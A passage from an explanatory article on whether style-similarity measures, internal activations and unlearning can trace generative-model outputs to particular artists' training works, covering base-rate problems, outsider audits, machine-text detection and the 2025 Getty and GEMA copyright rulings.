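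Common phrases match something in any large collection, so the search needs a threshold. Texts written after the model's training can show how often matches occur by chance, as in the check by Cooper and colleagues. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a statistical test that determines how high an extraction score must be to support a claim of memorisation.

Image searches also have to cover parts of pictures. The templates that Hintersdorf and colleagues studied scored only 0.04 for similarity to the original training images, because the copied part was an object or a layout. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) offers a way to find such parts by comparing the model with one that has learned less about the image, such as a model without prompts. If patch mosaics are common, researchers should also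 report results separately for small and large regions, since almost any small patch will have a close match somewhere.

If 1,000 independent outputs contain no copies, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Carlini and colleagues confirmed copies for a far smaller share of captions, so a small random sample of prompts would probably miss the copying. Researchers should deliberately include famous works in the test and report those results separately.

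## Can style representations trace an output to the works behind it?

A painter who finds a generated picture that looks like her own work might want to know how closely it resembles her work and whether the model used an internal representation of her style to produce it. She might also want to know whether her works caused it, meaning that a model trained without them would have produced something else.

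The works an output resembles can differ from the training works that shaped it. A model trained only on paintings by Monet's followers could still produce a picture that resembles a Monet. A model trained on Monet's own paintings might learn from them how light breaks up on water, then use this in a picture of a lake that nobody would connect with him.

Resemblance is the easiest to measure because it requires only the picture and some of the artist's works. To show that the model used a representation, researchers need the model's activations and preferably an intervention. To show that the artist's works caused the output, they need to compare the model with one trained on different data.

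### Measuring resemblance

For images, a common measure of resemblance is CSD, the network that Zarei and colleagues used to check whether an artist's style had disappeared. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They searched the captions of 12 million web images for the names of artists, movements and media, and after removing duplicates they had 511,921 images with 3,840 different tags. They then fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to give similar embeddings to images that share a tag.

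Somepalli and colleagues also trained their model to match altered versions of the same picture. They only flipped, rotated or resized the pictures, which leaves colour and texture intact. Object-recognition networks often learn from versions with changed colours or added blur, which teaches them to ignore style.

In a test on 16,006 paintings from WikiArt, CSD searched 64,090 other pictures for the one most similar to each painting. The match was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, which is high given that there were 1,119 artists to choose from. Most errors were between artists in the same movement. CSD confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, for example, and Picasso with Georges Braque.

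Generated pictures are much harder to match to the right artist, which for them means the artist named in the prompt. The table shows how often the closest match was by the right artist.

| Pictures | CSD | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real paintings | 64.6% | 59.4% |
| Generated, no subject given | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| Generated, a woman | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| Generated, a house | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Generated, a dog | 4.9% | 2.3% |

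The rows are not strictly comparable, because the generated pictures were matched against the tagged web images instead of WikiArt. Stable Diffusion 2.1 may also have failed to imitate some of the artists, in which case a miss is not an error by CSD. Still, the sharp drop when the prompt specifies a subject suggests that part of the resemblance comes from the subjects an artist usually painted.

CSD is a separate network, so it can't show how the generator itself distinguishes artists. Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos (2024) take their measurements from the generator in *IntroStyle*. They add a little noise to a picture, run it through Stable Diffusion 2.1 with an empty prompt, and record the activations in one of the up blocks. Each channel of these activations has a value at every position in the picture. The method keeps only each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ, which discards where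 things are, much as a Gram matrix does. The distance d between two pictures is:

```
d² = Σ_c [ (μ_c − μ'_c)² + (σ_c − σ'_c)² ]
```

If a channel averages 2 in both pictures but has a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 3 in the second, it adds 4 to the squared distance.

IntroStyle found the right artist for 88.7% of WikiArt paintings without any training on style, compared with 64.6% for CSD. This gain is surprisingly large, and some of it may not be due to style. When Kumar and colleagues accepted a correct match anywhere among the 100 closest pictures, IntroStyle's rate rose only to 94.1%, while CSD's rose to 95.6%. IntroStyle therefore tends to find the artist in the closest picture or not at all. One possible reason is that many scans of a painter's works come from the same museum or book, with the same lighting and processing, which simple channel statistics could detect. Testing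 IntroStyle on scans of the same paintings from different sources would help to rule this out.

A second test avoids the problem of scans. Kumar and colleagues generated 60,000 pictures that combine the styles of 50 artists with the subjects of 100 paintings. IntroStyle scored 0.823 for retrieving the right style, compared with 0.636 for CSD, and was less likely to retrieve pictures with the same subject. However, the test may favor IntroStyle, because the pictures were generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same model whose activations IntroStyle uses.

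Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026) try to subtract the subject in *StyleDecoupler*. They start from the observation that CLIP's embeddings contain both style and content, because captions mention both, whereas DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, mostly ignores style. They train DINOv2 to use the same space as CLIP and treat its output as a measure of content. They also have GPT-4o describe each picture's style and content, and add the embeddings of these descriptions to the corresponding vectors. With s for the combined CLIP vector and c for the content vector, both of length 1, the method computes:

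```
s_pure = s − α (s·c) c,   with α = 1 − s·c
```

If α were 1, this would be the same subtraction that Prokopiou and colleagues used to separate pitch from note length. But α shrinks as the overlap grows, so the method removes a smaller share of it when style and subject are harder to separate. Before rescaling the result to length 1, the method reduces an overlap of 0.2 to 0.04, but an overlap of 0.9 only to 0.81. Jia and colleagues want to preserve natural links between style and subject, but for an artist who always painted the sea, their method would leave most of the sea in the style vector.

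In tests by Jia and colleagues, StyleDecoupler is about level with CSD on WikiArt (63.6% against 63.1%). It does much better than CSD on WeART, a new collection of 280,000 works that shares only 3% of its artists with WikiArt. It finds the right artist for 70.3% of WeART works, compared with 60.2% for CSD, and for Chinese art the figures are 63.9% and 37.8%. Ordinary CLIP reaches 66.8% on WeART, so CSD's extra training seems to have made it worse on unfamiliar art. About half of StyleDecoupler's gain over CLIP comes from GPT-4o's descriptions and half from the subtraction. The tests did not include IntroStyle.

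### Levitan's forests and Goya's etchings

Researchers often go further than looking for the closest match and treat the CSD score itself as a measure of how much of an artist's style a picture contains. Somepalli and colleagues suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and that one above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. Frochte (2026) tested this kind of reading in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, using 1,645 works by 89 artists. For each artist k, the test compares two medians:

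```
gap_k = median similarity among k's own works
        − highest median similarity between k's works and another artist's
```

The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. For example, works by the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan have a median similarity of 0.289 with one another but 0.319 with works by Ivan Shishkin, who also painted Russian forests. CLIP and two other networks also had difficulty telling apart artists of the same school, so switching networks is unlikely to solve the problem.

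The failure rate grows with the number of artists, because every new artist is another possible match. In a WikiArt collection, it rose from 4.7% with 32 artists to 14.8% with 128. In a collection of 1,639 artists, it was 39.4%.

Frochte then had four recent image models imitate eight of the artists, using prompts that named the artist, the technique and a subject from one of the artist's works. For four artists with a positive gap, the artist's own works scored highest for 88 of 95 pictures. For four with a negative gap, the artist's own works scored highest for only 1 of 92. Of the 24 pictures imitating Levitan, 19 scored highest for Shishkin.

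An experiment with fine-tuned models is more relevant to tracing, because some of the works that influenced the output are known. Frochte fine-tuned an image model on Levitan's paintings and generated 60 pictures. By CSD score, 51 of them were closer to Shishkin than to Levitan. When the model was fine-tuned on the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, 58 of 60 pictures were closer to another artist, as were all 57 pictures for the Victorian painter Frederic Leighton. Frochte also tried a correction that lowers the score of pictures with many close neighbours. It assigned 44 of the 60 pictures generated for Kyōsai to him, but only 18 of those for Levitan and 2 of those for Leighton to the right painter.

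A positive gap can also mislead. Francisco Goya has one of the largest gaps, but all his works in the collection are etchings. When Frochte removed Goya's name from the prompts and kept the technique and subject, Goya's works still had the highest score for all 18 pictures, so the CSD scores evidently reflected the etching technique rather than Goya's own style.

### Searching through 10,000 artists

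It would be hard to pick one artist out of a large training set, even with a much better test. Suppose that one of 10,000 artists is the source of a picture. The test detects the true source 95% of the time and wrongly flags any other artist 1% of the time.

```
correct flags: 1 × 0.95      = 0.95
false flags:   9,999 × 0.01  ≈ 100
share correct: 0.95 / 100.94 ≈ 0.9%
```

On average the test wrongly flags about 100 artists, and fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because nearly all the flags are false alarms among the other 9,999 artists. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the flags to be correct.

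Testing several pictures mostly repeats the same errors, because style errors are not independent. A test that mistakes one Levitan imitation for a Shishkin will probably do the same with the next one. If the errors were independent, requiring a flag on three pictures in a row would leave an average of 0.01 false alarms and still detect the true source 86% of the time. About 99% of the remaining flags would then be correct.

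Errors are also more common among the most plausible candidates. Frochte measured how often CSD scores two works by the same artist higher than two works by different artists. It did so 89% of the time when the different artists were chosen at random, but only 71% of the time when the second artist was the first one's closest match.

The same test is more convincing when there is already good reason to suspect a particular artist. If other evidence puts the probability that the artist is the source at 50%, a flag raises it to 99%. This no longer holds if 10,000 artists each test themselves and only those who are flagged come forward, because that amounts to the original search.

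Naming only the highest-scoring artist avoids the hundred flags, but it always names someone, even if the true source is an unknown imitator who isn't among the candidates.

### From internal responses to training images

None of these tests shows that the model used a representation of the artist. IntroStyle comes closest, but like a probe, it shows only what the model can distinguish. One could test whether the model uses a candidate style feature by ablating it and regenerating the picture from the same prompt and noise. Even then, a feature that several artists share might identify only their school.

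Even a feature that responded only to Levitan would not be enough to trace an output to his paintings, because the model could have learned the feature from prints, photographs or imitations.

In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to connect internal responses with training images through a method called CADT. At several denoising steps, they run the model twice on the same noisy picture, once with the style in the prompt and once with a reference in its place. The difference between the activations is the response to the style:

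```
R_t = h(x_t, style) − h(x_t, reference)
```

They record how strong this response is and how it changes from step to step. They do the same for the training images, then rank these images by how similar their responses are to the generated picture's, giving less weight to patterns that most training images share.

CADT was tested on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 12,500 paintings in five styles, including ukiyo-e and Baroque. For generated pictures in one of these styles, the training image CADT ranked highest always had the right style, compared with 96.4% of the time for the best older method. For pictures of a cat or dog in a given style, CADT's top match had the right style 90% of the time and the right animal 30% of the time, though only 30 pictures passed the checks for this test.

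These scores count any training image with the right label as correct, and each style had 2,500 images on average. A Baroque painting that had no effect on the picture would count as much as one that the model relied on. Zhang and colleagues say that removing an image from their comparison is not equivalent to removing it from training. They also retrained models without one style and found that the errors rose most on new pictures in that style. This confirms that the style's images matter as a group, but it doesn't test the ranking.

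### GUDA: what changes when a style is missing

The most direct way to test whether training images contributed to an output is to retrain the model without them. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes such a test, in which researchers remove the images that an attribution method ranks highest and measure how much worse the retrained model predicts the generated picture. According to the paper, training images that look similar to the output are not necessarily the ones whose removal matters.

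Retraining a large model once for every artist would be far too expensive. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) approximate it with unlearning in *GUDA*. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a model trained on all the styles.
2. For each style k, copy the model and train the copy to forget that style. When the prompt describes style k, the copy learns to respond as the original would to the same subject in another style. For example, "dynamic forms" and "energetic" might become "grayscale" and "sketchy". For pictures in the remaining styles, the copy learns to match the original model.
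3. Estimate how probable the generated picture x is under the original model and under each copy, given the prompt c, and subtract:

```
score_k = ELBO(x | c, original) − ELBO(x | c, copy without k)
```

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) is a lower limit on the log probability, and researchers can calculate it from the model's noise predictions. If it is −100 for the original model, −108 for the copy without Cubism and −101 for the copy without the Cartoon style, Cubism scores 8 and Cartoon scores 1. The higher score for Cubism means that the picture depends more on the Cubist training images than on the Cartoon ones.

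To check the approximation, Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 60 styles of UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark of restyled photographs. For each of 16 styles, they also repeated the fine-tuning without that style. They then generated 320 pictures from prompts that described a style but didn't name it. The table shows how often each method's most influential style matched that of the retrained models, how much their top three styles overlapped, and the total computing time.

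| Method | Same top style | Top-three overlap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 45.6% | 0.405 | 8 h 54 min |
| CLIP similarity | 33.8% | 0.291 | under 1 min |
| Unlearning the generated picture | 4.7% | 0.249 | 158 h 33 min |
| Retrained models | – | – | 46 h 8 min |

Random guessing would match the retrained models' top style about 6% of the time. GUDA does far better, but its top style still differs from theirs for more than half of the pictures. CLIP similarity gives a different top style for two-thirds, so the style a picture most resembles is often not the one whose removal affects it most. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since two sets of retrained models would not always give the same top style either.

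Similarity was a better guide on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cars and horses. It agreed with retraining on 66.2% of pictures, compared with 72.7% for GUDA. The gap was smaller there, perhaps because the classes look so different.

GUDA's test covers only what the fine-tuning added, because the retrained models also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5. To trace an output to Picasso's works, researchers would have to remove them from Stable Diffusion's original training data as well.

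The computing time would also grow with the number of artists. Preparing 16 copies took 7 hours and 18 minutes, or about 27 minutes each. At that rate, preparing copies for 10,000 artists would take about 190 days on the same hardware, and comparing one picture with all of them would take roughly three hours.

### When either of two painters would have been enough

Removing one artist at a time can miss influence that artists share, and better unlearning can't fix this. Suppose a model learns to paint misty birch forests if its training data include works by either Levitan or Shishkin. Removing only one of them changes nothing, because the other's works are enough. Both painters therefore score 0, although removing both would destroy the ability.

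This problem would most affect artists with many imitators. If thousands of pictures on the web copy an artist's style, a model may produce almost the same picture without training on the artist's own works. The artist might then get a low score because their style is influential.

One remedy is to remove whole schools of artists from the training data, which reliably measures a school's effect but not the effect of each member. Another is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, which Murata and colleagues discuss as an alternative. It averages the effect of adding each artist over every order in which the artists could join. Suppose the ability to paint birch forests is worth 10 and either of two painters can supply it. Whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5 on average. This is arguably fairer, but it no longer measures what would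 happen without one artist, and it requires many more combinations of training data.

### Could an outsider prove that an artist's work was used?

An artist who wants to audit a commercial model can usually only write prompts and look at the results. The kind of access limits what the audit can show:

| Access | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Resemblance, and copies of particular works |
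| Model weights | Which features affect the style, and how well the model predicts particular works |
| Training data | Whether the works, or copies of them, are included |
| Training data and the means to retrain | Whether the works changed an output |

Prompts alone seemed to reveal a change in Stable Diffusion's training data in the case of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Somepalli and colleagues found that version 1.4 could imitate him, but that pictures from version 2.1 had low CSD scores and looked little like his work. They later learned of a report that the developers had left his work out of the training data for 2.1. On the same kind of evidence, they suggested that the work of five other artists was also missing or had been removed later.

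A low score is only weak evidence that an artist's work was left out of the training data, though. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, so it could respond less to an artist's name even if it had been trained on the artist's pictures. Frochte asked FLUX.1-dev for pictures in the style of Van Gogh, Monet and Klimt, and each painter's own works scored highest for fewer than 3% of the pictures in that painter's style. Yet a training set of web images very likely includes work by these painters.

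A high score doesn't prove that an artist's work was in the training data, because the model could have learned the style from imitators. Captions make this more likely, since someone who uploads an imitation may well caption it "in the style of Van Gogh", and an image model trained on it then learns to associate his name with the imitation. CSD has a similar problem, because Somepalli and colleagues also took its tags from captions.

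Near-exact copies are much stronger evidence, but the extraction experiments showed that models produce them for only a small share of their training images. Most artists would find none, even if their works were in the training data.

A fairer audit would compare how well the model predicts an artist's published works and works the artist has kept private. Learning the style from imitators should help the model predict both groups equally. If it predicts the published works better, it has probably seen them or copies of them. Cooper and colleagues used a similar control when they tested language models on books published after training.

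The artist would have to choose at random which works to publish. Otherwise the published works may be easier to predict because they are more typical. With ten published and ten private works, the chance that every published work has a lower prediction error than every private one by luck is 1 in 184,756. This test needs the model's weights, or at least its prediction errors, which most commercial services don't provide. It also can't help with pictures that are already public, because the artist has to make the random choice before publishing.

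### Machine-written text and a model's own writing

A related task for text is deciding whether a person or a machine wrote it. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B that distinguish the two in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They found that modern language models have a recognisable style, particularly in information-dense texts, although prompts that specify a personal style can make the output more human-like. The base-rate problem applies here too. If 1% of a school's essays are machine-written and a detector has the error rates in the earlier example, about half of the essays it flags will have been written by people.

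Some models can also recognise their own writing. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that the chat model Llama3-8b-Instruct could reliably distinguish its own texts from human ones, but the base version could not. The chat model probably learned this by seeing its own outputs during later training. Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the residual stream that affects the judgment. Adding it made the model label texts it had not written as its own, and subtracting it made the model label its own texts as written by others.

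This is better causal evidence than most studies of human authors provide. But the direction controls whether the model labels a text as its own, not the style of the text. Researchers can change that label by adding a vector, so a model's output that it wrote a text is poor evidence that it did.

### What copyright covers

Copyright protects particular works but generally not style itself. US law excludes ideas and methods from protection, and the US Copyright Office's 2024 report on digital replicas recommended against including artistic style in a new federal right. So showing that a model has a feature for an artist's style would not establish infringement. Evidence that the model has stored or reproduced particular works matters more, and two courts reached different conclusions about this in November 2025.

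In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model does not store or reproduce them. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

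A week after the London ruling, the Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about ChatGPT reproducing the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models contained the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though the text was stored only as numerical weights. The judgment was not yet final when issued.

The two cases involved different laws and evidence. The Munich court had outputs that matched particular lyrics. Extraction tests provide this kind of evidence, but style scores do not.
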